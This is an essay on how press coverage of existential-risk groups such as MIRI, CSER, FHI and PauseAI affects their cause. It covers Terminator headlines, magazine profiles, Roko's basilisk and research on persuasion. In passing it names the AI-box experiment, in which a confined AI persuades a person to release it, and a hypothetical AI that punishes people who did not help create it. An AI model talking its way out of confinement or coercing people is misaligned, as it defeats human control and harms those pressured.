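# Does dismissive publicity help or hurt organisations that warn of existential risk?

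## The organisations and how the press has presented them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking as executive director of a Cambridge research centre on the subject, gives nearly the same definition in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, with the example of an asteroid strike like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. Most of the organisations that warn of such risks are chiefly concerned with artificial intelligence. Journalists have often covered them as cranks, cultists or science-fiction fans. Since at least 2010, the organisations' supporters have argued about whether this coverage discredits the cause or helps it by making people aware of a danger they would otherwise never have heard of.

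The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the groups discussed here. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that giving such an AI human values would be a separate problem, and the institute began to work on it. His blog posts on reasoning and AI led to LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument about publicity took place. The institute took its current name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that research bodies tend to choose very general names and that the new name suited its move towards technical work. It now calls for a halt to AI development.

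Two of the other organisations were founded at British universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and announced it in 2012. Campaign groups came later. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma started the group in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026.

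The frame of a news story is what it puts first, what it compares the subject to, and whose judgement it adopts. Valence is whether a message is favourable or unfavourable to its subject. Awareness is knowing that a group or an idea exists, whatever one thinks of it. Dismissive framing is coverage that presents a group as silly, deluded, cultish or self-serving instead of weighing its claims. A critic who works through MIRI's argument and rejects it has written something unfavourable but not dismissive, while a friendly reporter who opens with a killer robot may have written something favourable but dismissive.

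### The Cambridge launch of November 2012

CSER's launch is useful here because the original announcement survives and can be compared with the stories journalists made from it. On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge described a proposed centre for technologies that might threaten the species, from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", although most of the release is about AI. The press office began with Jack Good, the mathematician who predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965 and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also reported Tallinn's remark that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The release did not mention robots or an uprising. Price's comparison was with gorillas, which he said are dying out because people control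 their environment, not because people are hostile to them.

The headlines were mostly about robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and a passage on Skynet, the rogue computer system in the Terminator films. The Register, a technology tabloid, ran the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) used both "believe it or not" and "Terminator style" in its opening sentence. Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* repeated the phrase "terminator studies" directly above an accurate list of four threats, three of them unrelated to robots. Hui (2012) wrote a more sober report for the Associated Press, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to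 humans*, but even she began by asking whether machines taking over was "just the stuff of science fiction".

Readers on LessWrong noticed the science-fiction references in the press coverage within a day or two. In the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), one reader checked 16 news stories. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 named the films in the text. Only one, the New Scientist article *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), had no science-fiction reference of the kinds the reader looked for. It put runaway robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

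This is a rough count. Forum members had picked the 16 stories, at a time when Google News listed 119 sources, and nobody checked the reader's tally. It also records what journalists compared the centre to (frame), but not whether the coverage was favourable (valence). The BBC story is fairly respectful below its robot picture. It reports that the researchers thought the idea "demanded mature attention" and quotes Price on "machines that are not malicious". The Guardian's only Terminator reference was in the header, above a plain article by Rees. Either piece would have given readers something close to what Cambridge had announced, but not if they saw only the top. The experiments on Terminator comparisons, discussed later, are a better guide to what readers take in.

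A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog offered an explanation, without assuming malice, for why so many newsrooms used the Terminator. Contrast sells, and "staid old Cambridge" studying wild future threats is a good contrast. Illustrators need an image that everybody already knows, and for automation gone wrong that image is the Terminator, even where the researchers have explained that they mean something else. News outlets then copy one another, and the next journalist forms an impression of the subject from the pictures the last one used. The concern in the post is that readers apply a "silliness heuristic", a snap judgement from surface features that a message isn't worth considering, and so anything linked to a silly thing seems silly too.

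Price had expected this. He conceded in the university's release that the ideas could seem far-fetched, and argued that keeping real risks outside "serious" investigation for such sociological reasons was an added danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at FHI, said in the LessWrong thread that CSER had run a deliberate "media splash". His comment included both sides of the later argument. He was unhappy with the Sunday Times article in particular, but thought that even getting the term "existential risk" into circulation was a gain.

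Supporters felt that more than the pictures was unfair. In August 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander published a satire on Slate Star Codex, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, which applied the habits of AI coverage to dangers that everyone takes seriously. His imagined journalists illustrate a rigorous article on climate change with a still from *The Day After Tomorrow*, warn that nuclear war could end civilisation and also put thousands of people out of work, and call an incurable plague "fascinating to think about" for readers who like microbiology. They also report that experts have found that one Russian battalion can't make parachute drops at night, and have concluded that Russia will not invade Ukraine. Through these examples Alexander criticises journalists for borrowing drama from films, losing their sense of scale, treating a danger as a hobby, and presenting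 the refutation of a single scenario as a refutation of the whole. He hardly complains of hostility. He wanted journalists to treat the claim about AI risk as a claim about the world, and he added that they had done "a much better job than I expected".

### Four kinds of dismissive frame

Four frames recur in the press coverage. The mildest is science fiction, as in the BBC story of November 2012. Stories that use this frame associate the idea with film plots without stating an objection that anyone could answer.

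The cult or crank frame shifts attention from an idea to the people who hold it. Cade Metz used it in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, published in The New York Times on 4 August 2025. The article profiles the Rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong. Metz called their Berkeley headquarters a temple, compared a weekly reading group to Bible study, and described their worries about AI as "near-religious". Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, asked in the article how much more "cult-y" the group would have to become to count as a cult.

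Readers disagreed about whether Cade Metz's article on Lighthaven was fair. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025), a community member, asked Metz why he had used the word "near-religious" when "their concerns about AI" would have informed readers just as well. ZMD objected more strongly to the audio commentary, in which Metz had spoken of "an argument based on faith", because ZMD saw a difference between an uncertain argument from probabilities and a leap of faith. Metz replied that he was writing for laypeople, that nobody knew how to build the machines being discussed, and that members of the community used stronger language about themselves. SFist, a local news site, thought the same article was too favourable. Its *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) complained that the article left out the "probably actual cult"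 that had split off from the movement. Since one article drew charges of bias in both directions, there is reason for caution when a supporter or an opponent reports that coverage was hostile. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres extends the religious comparison beyond people who warn about AI to those who want it to advance as fast as possible.

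The other two frames were prominent in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Within days the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were publicly urging a slowdown. Some commentators asked what the companies stood to gain.

The clearest statement of the sales-pitch frame is *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published on 9 October by Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College. Serazio (2026) argues that companies heading for trillion-dollar stock-market listings need investors to believe that they sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the species. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails". He says explicitly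 that the risks may also be real, and that a warning can work as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it to. The science writer Philip Ball went further two days earlier in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that replies should address its framing rather than its probabilities.

The fourth frame is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether the executives were sincere. She argued that their warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, and offered a "highly convenient" way to talk about something else.

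These last two frames mainly target companies and billionaires. MIRI and PauseAI have no AI product to sell, but they share the message and so attract some of the same suspicion. Ball mentions the 2025 book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in his argument, and the questions PauseAI answers for newcomers include whether AI companies push the extinction story to manipulate the public.

Coverage that dismisses a claim without weighing it may still be fair criticism of the people making it. Metz reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of the Rationalists and their allies, had stolen $8 billion from his customers, and that critics had alleged sexual harassment in the community's group houses. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) sets out a longer history of this kind and argues that it matters because the community's alumni now ask for public trust on AI. That seems reasonable.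 When people ask to be believed on a question that most of the public cannot check, their conduct and financial interests bear on how far to trust them, though not on whether a machine could escape human control.

### Three outcomes

Dismissive coverage can affect an organisation's reputation, its donations, the staff it can hire and the officials who will see it. It can also affect whether people believe in the risk and whether they support action such as regulation or a pause. A single story can push these in different directions because each depends on a different judgement. For example, a reader may think Yudkowsky absurd and still start to wonder whether AI is dangerous.

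In his Times profile, Metz writes that Rationalist thought has influenced several leading figures in AI, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Such people stop short of calling themselves Rationalists, he writes, often because the label has invited ridicule for years. The Future of Humanity Institute's research topics also spread while the institute itself closed, though the press had no part in the closure. In its closing statement, the institute blames a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and observes that AI laboratories and government agencies now pursue the topics it once studied at the margins of a single department.

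Readers' belief in the danger and their support for action can also change independently. A reader persuaded by Lennard will take extinction less seriously but may want tighter control of AI companies. One persuaded by Serazio may trust Anthropic less without changing their view of the danger. Belief could also rise while support falls, if a reader decides that catastrophe is coming and nothing can prevent it. Polls taken in September 2026 bear on which of these happened that autumn. A march in London also suggests that belief and support are only loosely linked. On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's rally for a moratorium, hundreds of people marched there behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to Mills, they too wanted urgent regulation of AI, along with a halt to the expansion of data centres, which they sought for environmental reasons.

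## The case that dismissive publicity does harm

The fullest early case for harm is *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, which a graduate student in mathematics posted on LessWrong in August 2010 under the name multifoliaterose. The post criticised Yudkowsky's public statements on behalf of SIAI, as MIRI was then called, rather than press coverage. But its reasoning also applies to hostile coverage, because it explains how contempt for one person could hurt a cause.

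multifoliaterose wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, and the obvious way to achieve that is to talk about it. The trouble starts when the speaker makes a claim that the listener can't believe. Borrowing a metaphor from Scott Alexander, multifoliaterose described the brain as keeping a running score for everything it meets, like the votes on a LessWrong comment. The listener votes down the claim, then the speaker's other claims, and then, on learning that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, votes down that cause too. The reaction is stronger if the listener suspects the speaker of angling for status. Other people never hear the original claim at all. They notice that their peers find it ridiculous, and they keep away from the subject so that nobody will link them with it.

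This argument relies on reputation spillover, in which a bad opinion of a group spreads to the cause it promotes or to other groups working on that cause. If every step holds, an organisation with low enough credibility makes the danger it warns of more likely, because fewer capable people work on preventing it. multifoliaterose drew that conclusion and added that it was true "whether or not the speakers' claims are valid". The main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, would take over "seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague would have the job of recognising the next Yudkowsky if one turned up. Even if this was accurate, listeners could not check it and would probably hear it as boasting. multifoliaterose advised donors to withhold money from SIAI until it required its staff to be more careful about such claims.

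The evidence for this was thin. multifoliaterose had met many clever people at graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. multifoliaterose inferred from this that they were less inclined to think about existential risk than before they had heard of him. But nobody had asked them beforehand, and they might have dismissed the idea whoever presented it.

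Whether mockery does net harm also depends on what its audience would have heard otherwise. Suppose that 1,000 people read a mocking article, that 100 of them would later have heard the argument from somebody they trusted, and that 20 of those would have accepted it. If the article reduces that number from 20 to 10, it has to win over 10 of the other 900, who would have heard nothing, to make up for the loss. In 2010 there were few credible messengers, so mockery could do little harm of this kind. It can do more once respected scientists take up the warning, although readers who hear it from several such people also have less reason to judge it by one odd spokesman.

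### Replies and second thoughts

multifoliaterose reported two replies from people at SIAI. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, accepted that the institute had done the idea some damage but thought that its overall effect was positive. multifoliaterose replied that donors should hold back their money even so, as a way of making the staff more careful. Vassar's position, as multifoliaterose understood it, was that anyone who gave up on existential risk because of remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be worth having. multifoliaterose did not find this credible, but allowed for a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to clarify in public.

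The view attributed to Vassar is the weaker reply. It might be enough if the cause needed only a handful of researchers who judge every argument on its merits. But a commenter in the same thread described a politician or billionaire who wants to do the right thing but can't follow the technical argument. The AI experts tell this person that there is no risk and that SIAI is a cult. SIAI answers that the experts are wrong and that SIAI is humanity's only hope. Someone in that position has to go by reputation, and doing so isn't irrational.

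Commenters in the thread also accidentally demonstrated the problem. One cited Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had read Yudkowsky's work and remained unconvinced. Another answered that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his doubt was not strong evidence of anything. A third called this a terrible argument, since a person can be wrong about one subject and right about another. The reply was that someone who can't reach a sane conclusion on one topic is less likely to reach one elsewhere.

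That reply seems partly right. It is often fair to trust a speaker less because of one bad belief, especially if the listener can't check the speaker's other claims. Taking the cause less seriously is harder to justify. If a speaker has poor judgement, a listener should give their testimony little weight, and so should think roughly what they thought before about the danger. multifoliaterose's argument depends on listeners overreacting and ending up less receptive than they started. People may well do this, but establishing it takes experiments, which are discussed later.

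Within weeks multifoliaterose had revised this judgement of SIAI. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted on 1 October 2010, the student wrote that long conversations with Shulman had exposed "crucial misconceptions" about the institute. multifoliaterose now saw value in some of its activities and thought better of some of its policies. The post also allowed that Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy might be "positive and highly significant", which is hard to reconcile with the original charge that SIAI was poisoning the subject. According to a note added to the first post on 24 February 2014, that post had rested on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI", and its concerns had been legitimate but less important than they seemed, and did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014.

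multifoliaterose was correcting a picture of the organisation, and did not withdraw the account of how listeners react. Others have gone on using it. *please be serious*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to Yudkowsky's more recent public image. Its author believes that AI threatens humanity and worries that Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is probably doomed, has too little reason to protect his reputation. The post cites a poll on a discussion board for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 respondents answered "No" when asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously. Besides being self-selected, the respondents were judging one man. Some of the 300 may have been worried about AI all the same.

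### Silliness and weirdness

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, wrote the Practical Ethics post about the 2012 Terminator headlines, *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He distinguishes several reasons why people dismiss a message. It may seem absurd or plainly false, or have no practical use to them. It may be associated with low-status people, so that anyone who considers it risks looking foolish. It may also have too few supporters, or offend against something the listener's community holds sacred. Only apparent absurdity or falsehood bears on whether the message is true. The people multifoliaterose described, who avoid the subject for fear of being linked with it, are concerned about status.

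Sandberg grants that the silliness heuristic filters out a lot of nonsense, such as research into the risk that demon-summoners will destroy the world, which hardly anyone would or should fund. But he objects that the filter depends on past experience, which nobody has of an unprecedented technology. He suspects that many people dismiss the risk from machine intelligence as they would the risk from demon-summoners, so they never consult experts or find out that the experts disagree.

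Sandberg considers ways to avoid this reaction, most of them unpromising. Researchers could describe their work so blandly that no popular outlet would bother to misrepresent it (he suggests "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions"), but then the public and funders wouldn't care about it either. They could speak only to important people, but these are often more sensitive than others to social and political embarrassment. They could play down whatever sounds radical, but they would soon be trying to silence franker colleagues. Sandberg prefers to lead people gradually from one sensible proposition to the next. That doesn't fit in a news story, and he concedes that it may take a lifetime.

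Wildeford (2014), writing as Peter Hurford, turned a similar idea into personal advice. *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* argued that people will tolerate only so much strangeness from one person. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of revival) and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but would have a better chance by pressing only one of these and being otherwise ordinary. Wildeford applied the same thinking to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He suggested that it should perhaps separate its causes and leave AI risk to MIRI, which would limit spillover between them.

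Wildeford warned that he did not think the evidence for his idea was very strong. A commenter told him that social psychologists already called it "idiosyncrasy credits". Edwin Hollander had used the phrase in the 1950s for the freedom to deviate that people earn from a group by first conforming and proving useful. Hollander's version has no fixed allowance, and several of Wildeford's readers objected to the word "set" in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”*. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader thought that Yudkowsky had earned extra points by writing a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and another replied that he had lost points with anybody who finds fantasy weird.

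It is also hard for speakers to tell how an audience sees them. A man in the same discussion reported that wearing a dress in public seemed to win him credit with progressives, who were his likeliest supporters anyway. A progressive reader replied that the cat ears he had worn to a workshop had counted against him until he came across as "smart and sane" in conversation. So even a friendly audience may think less of a speaker for oddities that the speaker believes are harmless.

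According to *The economy of weirdness* (2015), the effect of voicing several unpopular opinions depends on whether they offend the same people. If each opinion drives away half of the remaining audience, three of them leave an eighth. If the same people dislike all three, half the audience remains and may like the speaker better each time. In the second case, rationing such opinions is a mistake, provided that the speaker cares more about a few enthusiasts than about being acceptable to most people. In 2022 Wildeford commented under the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay that he was no longer sure it had done more good than harm. He now believed that effective altruism had enough credibility to risk some strangeness, and that strangeness had drawn attention to AI risk and other neglected subjects.

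### What readers might remember from Harper's

Advice about weirdness points assumes that a group controls what people learn about it, but in a magazine article the journalist decides. In *Come with us if you want to live*, Frank (2015) described for Harper's Magazine his visit to MIRI's office and a long weekend at a workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an associated organisation that teaches reasoning skills. He gave a fair short account of the worry about AI. He explained Bostrom's example of a machine with the goal of making paperclips that takes human bodies apart for the atoms, and he pointed out that "Nothing so misanthropic as Skynet is required", which the newspapers had missed in 2012.

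Frank also described a man in socks and sandals, an organisation whose staff were trying to live on three hours' sleep a night plus naps, and Yudkowsky, who "kept grimacing as if not quite in control of his face". He cited a survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers in which 40 people, or 2.4%, called themselves reactionaries. He devoted a long sentence to those 40, mentioning fascism, monarchy and rule by a gold-seeking alien called Fnargl.

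Frank's article in Harper's was subtitled "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". In a LessWrong thread about it, one reader wondered whether the community should do more to publicise its own surveys, which had found more liberals than libertarians and about as many socialists. Another thought this would be useless, because Harper's readers find libertarians unusual and liberals ordinary, so coverage would focus on any visible number of libertarians. As evidence, the commenter noted that no journalist had remarked on the near-total absence of ordinary conservatives. If that is right, a group can be careful about how strange it seems and still become known for its strangest members.

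The commenter Kawoomba thought the damage would last. Harper's readers who met the subject again would remember "something about a guy who can't control his face", have a good laugh and move on. The physical details were vivid, while the arguments got a few lines and usually a brief dismissal. Another commenter enjoyed the article but judged it a mild loss overall, writing, "And there's totally such a thing as bad press," especially for a group whose main goal was to persuade computer scientists, not to get the public's attention. This commenter thought it would be better to stay out of the headlines, to avoid "inoculating" people against MIRI's ideas, unless somebody could explain how a given article would reduce risk.

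ChristianKl, a third participant, answered that Harper's did not write for computer scientists, and asked whether anyone had had an unpleasant conversation at work because of the article. ChristianKl also suggested that the critics might be seeing hostility that was not there.

The hostile media effect is the tendency of committed supporters to see balanced coverage as biased against them. In a classic 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each side found the reports biased against it, and each predicted that they would turn neutral viewers against it. The second finding matters more here, because Kawoomba was also predicting what people outside the community would take away.

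The commenter who feared inoculation thought insiders would err in the other direction, because LessWrong members already like MIRI and may be charmed by a detail that strikes a stranger as sinister. The thread doesn't settle which bias was stronger. One reader accused Frank of "cheap shots" that came close to character assassination, while others found the article affectionate. Gwern, who had posted the excerpts, said it could have been much worse, since Frank hadn't spent half the article on frozen heads or on Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. All of these people knew the community well, and nobody had asked an ordinary subscriber.

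Frank joined the discussion and said he had not written the headlines, but accepted that readers would see them first. He expected the article to put some people off and to lead others to explore further, until what had seemed weird would "come to seem more normal". He said this had happened to him, "but it took months of exposure".

Frank's experience is evidence that the silliness reaction can wear off, but it is a poor guide to what happens to most readers, because he had an assignment to finish. He first "tried and failed to read Less Wrong", then went back to it before travelling to Berkeley. A subscriber who had the same first reaction would have no reason to go back. Familiarity didn't make Frank a convert either. He told the thread that he still struggled with the community's elitism.

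### Whether mockery works like a vaccine

People can become resistant to an argument by first meeting a weak or already rebutted version of it, an effect called inoculation. The idea comes from experiments by the psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s. He and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. The students worked through supporting arguments for some of these beliefs, and through a few opposing arguments with rebuttals for others. Two days later they read strong attacks on the beliefs. The attacks cut agreement roughly in half when students had had no preparation. Supporting arguments gave little protection, while rebuttals gave a good deal. In a companion experiment, rebuttals also helped against attacks that used arguments the students had not seen answered.

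McGuire argued that unquestioned beliefs are fragile, like an animal raised in a germ-free cage, because people have never practised defending them and see no need to. A weak attack motivates people to prepare a defence by showing them that the belief can be challenged, and the rebuttal gives them arguments to use. Later researchers also applied the method to contested subjects, including political campaigns.

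A mocking article can therefore act as a vaccine only if readers have a belief to protect, sense that somebody may attack it, and see a weak argument against it along with a rebuttal. Harper's readers in 2015 probably had such a belief, the unexamined assumption that machines will not kill everyone. A serious warning about AI would be the attack.

Most dismissive coverage doesn't present an argument and rebut it. A picture of the Terminator contains no argument, so it gives readers no practice in rebutting one, and neither does Metz's comparison of a reading group to Bible study. Such coverage may still put readers off through association, or by making them distrust the people it describes. But a reader who distrusts Yudkowsky can still listen to someone else make the argument, while an inoculated reader has learned to resist it whoever makes it.

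Frank's article comes a little closer. He states the argument, then adds that researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and whether a heroic team of rationalists is the best defence. But reporting a disagreement doesn't give readers a reply they can reuse. The habit Alexander satirised in 2014 is a better match. Experts refute one far-fetched scenario, and the journalist treats the whole danger as refuted. Someone who has read that robot armies are impractical has an answer ready for the next warning, even if that answer only rebuts a film plot. By analogy with McGuire and Papageorgis's companion experiment, reading the refutation might also make that person more resistant to better arguments.

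Comic coverage is also unlikely to make readers expect an attempt to change their minds, since it treats the subject as too silly to need a defence. The sales-pitch articles of autumn 2026 are more likely to do so. Serazio and Ball both tell readers that a powerful industry gains from their fear, and both give them a reply to use when they next hear about extinction. Of the coverage described so far, theirs comes nearest to meeting McGuire's conditions. But their reply is mostly about motive, so it should help readers resist warnings from the head of an AI company more than warnings from a scientist with nothing to sell.

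## The case that attention helps even when it mocks

Gwern was glad that Harper's had not dwelt on Roko's basilisk. Slate had already devoted a whole article to it, David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" (July 2014). In the LessWrong discussion that followed, one reader made a good case for welcoming an article that mocked the site.

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI built to do good might punish people who knew about existential risk but did not give all their spare money to reducing it. Fear of this punishment would have led them to help create the AI sooner. The AI would mainly target people who had thought about this argument, so hearing the argument was supposed to be dangerous, like meeting the gaze of the legendary basilisk.

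Other members mostly rejected the idea, because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. Roko thought his argument was a reason to avoid building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, and he wasn't asking for money. Yudkowsky rebuked him in capital letters, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject for several years. He later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never believed the argument, but had feared that some variant of it might do harm.

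According to LessWrong's own wiki page, *Roko's Basilisk*, the ban "had the opposite of its intended effect". Within months an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki, a site that aims to debunk pseudoscience, and inferred from the deletion that LessWrong members accepted the argument. Because members could not discuss it on their own forum, RationalWiki remained the main source for years. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it.

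It is hard to know how much of the basilisk's fame the ban caused. One commenter on the Slate article suspected that just as many people would have heard of it without the deletion, and that critics would have linked to the post as proof of what LessWrong believed. Successful suppression also goes unnoticed. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post that tried to correct the record, described a Reddit technology forum where a bot had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Still, the ban clearly gave Auerbach a better story, because it let him call the argument "quite literally forbidden knowledge", whereas a forum's rejection of a bad argument would not have been news.

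### Why one reader welcomed the Slate article

The LessWrong reader who welcomed Auerbach's article thought it was about as good as free publicity gets, though they did not believe that all publicity is good. Auerbach poked fun at the site, but he understood its ideas and explained a well-known puzzle in decision theory clearly enough for the reader's grandmother. The reader expected most people to forget the article and remember LessWrong only as a slightly weird, very technical place, which the reader considered accurate. The few who wanted to learn more were "exactly the people lesswrong wants to attract". That summer, a commenter in *Article in the Guardian about CSER* also doubted that all publicity is good, but allowed that "shoddy publicity pointing in the right direction" might be.

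One member of the thread disagreed, and thought Auerbach's last two paragraphs went well beyond poking fun. Auerbach had quoted a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", and he never established how many members believed in it. But another member, while giving interviews about Bitcoin, had been telling reporters that LessWrong was a source of positive stories. Several had shown interest, but none had written anything. If the realistic alternative to Auerbach's article was no article, the site had less to lose from it.

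The case for the article holds only if readers forget the mockery and those who look further are the right people. It is also a case about recruitment, so, like the argument against rationing weird opinions, it suits a forum that wants a few enthusiasts better than a campaign that needs most voters or most members of a parliament.

### What readers forget

Forgetting helps an organisation only if readers forget the contempt but remember the name. An article they forget completely has no effect. The best evidence on whether memory works this way comes from studies of book reviews and of the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget why they distrusted it. Psychologists could also test the claim directly by giving people a mocking article, a neutral one or none, and asking them weeks later what they remember and what they think of the group.

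Kawoomba made the opposite prediction about Harper's a few months later, expecting readers to remember Yudkowsky's face and forget the arguments. The same worry applies more strongly to Slate, because an AI that tortures people for not helping it is easier to remember than a puzzle in decision theory.

Ordinary readers may forget an article within weeks, but it remains available to any writer who wants to make the same joke to a new audience. The 2020 blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* described the idea as "basically a meme used to mock LW", or tech geeks more broadly. In July 2026, twelve years after Auerbach's article, another blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, quoted a critic who cited him on LessWrong users whom the basilisk had supposedly driven close to breakdown. The critic admitted that some people who warn about AI reject every version of the basilisk,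 but still considered the story revealing.

### Who looks further, and what they find

People can be curious about LessWrong for different reasons. In June 2014, a month before Auerbach's article, users of the discussion site MetaFilter were talking about the basilisk in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). One found it "pretty fascinating" and compared it to a Greg Egan novel. Another accused LessWrong of worshipping its leaders and calling that rationality. Both were interested enough to comment, but only the first sounds like a possible recruit.

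MIRI had already learned from its own recruiting that an appeal can attract the wrong audience. In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, recalled that Yudkowsky had spent the institute's early years appealing directly to people about AI. This brought in some good people, but it selected for an interest in future technology rather than the ability to think, and the replies to his basic arguments were "basically random". His essays on reasoning and his Harry Potter novel drew people who, in MIRI's experience, were much more likely to do something useful. Muehlhauser guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa might win five committed supporters with 1,000 pamphlets, while MIRI would need 100,000 to win as many.

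If that is right, a mocking article's subject matters at least as much as its tone. Auerbach's article did introduce its readers to some decision theory. LessWrong's wiki page quotes the blogger Ozy Frantz's view that looking weird can attract an audience open to new ideas. According to the same page, though, the basilisk may drive away conventional theoretical computer scientists, the people MIRI most needed.

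Readers who did look further in 2014 often found RationalWiki first. In November the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky's test of whether a confined AI could talk someone into letting it out, and added a joke about the basilisk. LessWrong members discussing the strip in *Todays xkcd* noticed that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top" of the Google results. LessWrong had no comparable page. Yudkowsky's explanations were scattered through Reddit comments, which one member said were less convincing than a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

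RationalWiki's page was hostile, but the editor who started it said in the Slate thread that he had written it because he couldn't keep answering emails one by one from anxious LessWrong readers, who were unable to discuss their worries on the forum. A 2021 copy of the page, *Roko's basilisk*, describes the idea as resting on "several other not at all robust propositions". Most LessWrong members would have agreed, but they objected to the suggestion that they believed the idea.

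Some members wanted to use the traffic from xkcd to promote their articles on confining an AI. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Others were annoyed that many people would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside an idea the strip mocked. LessWrong later lifted the ban and published its own wiki page, so part of this problem was within its control. An organisation that expects mockery can at least make sure that curious readers find a clear explanation in its own words.

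It could also check whether it was attracting the right people by examining its traffic after an article and asking new members what had brought them. That would miss anyone who looked and left. One LessWrong commenter described a brother who decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty", with the basilisk as a main example. This is a single anecdote, but a survey of new members would not have included him.

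### Hearing the idea at all

Supporters also value attention for reasons other than recruiting a few enthusiasts. One is that people can't take a danger seriously until they have heard of it. For this reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the spread of the term "existential risk" in 2012, despite the robot headlines. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, another commenter described conversations that began with the Terminator and moved through drones and Skynet to general AI and how to make it safe. On this view, a silly comparison gives people a starting point, and how much further they go depends on their curiosity.

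ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes a more sober version of the argument. Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as "basic awareness of the issue". The group finds that most of the lawmakers and journalists it reaches have never had the problem explained to them plainly, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win them over. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour describes ControlAI's method as a pipeline that first gets people's attention, through advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails to politicians, and then informs them.

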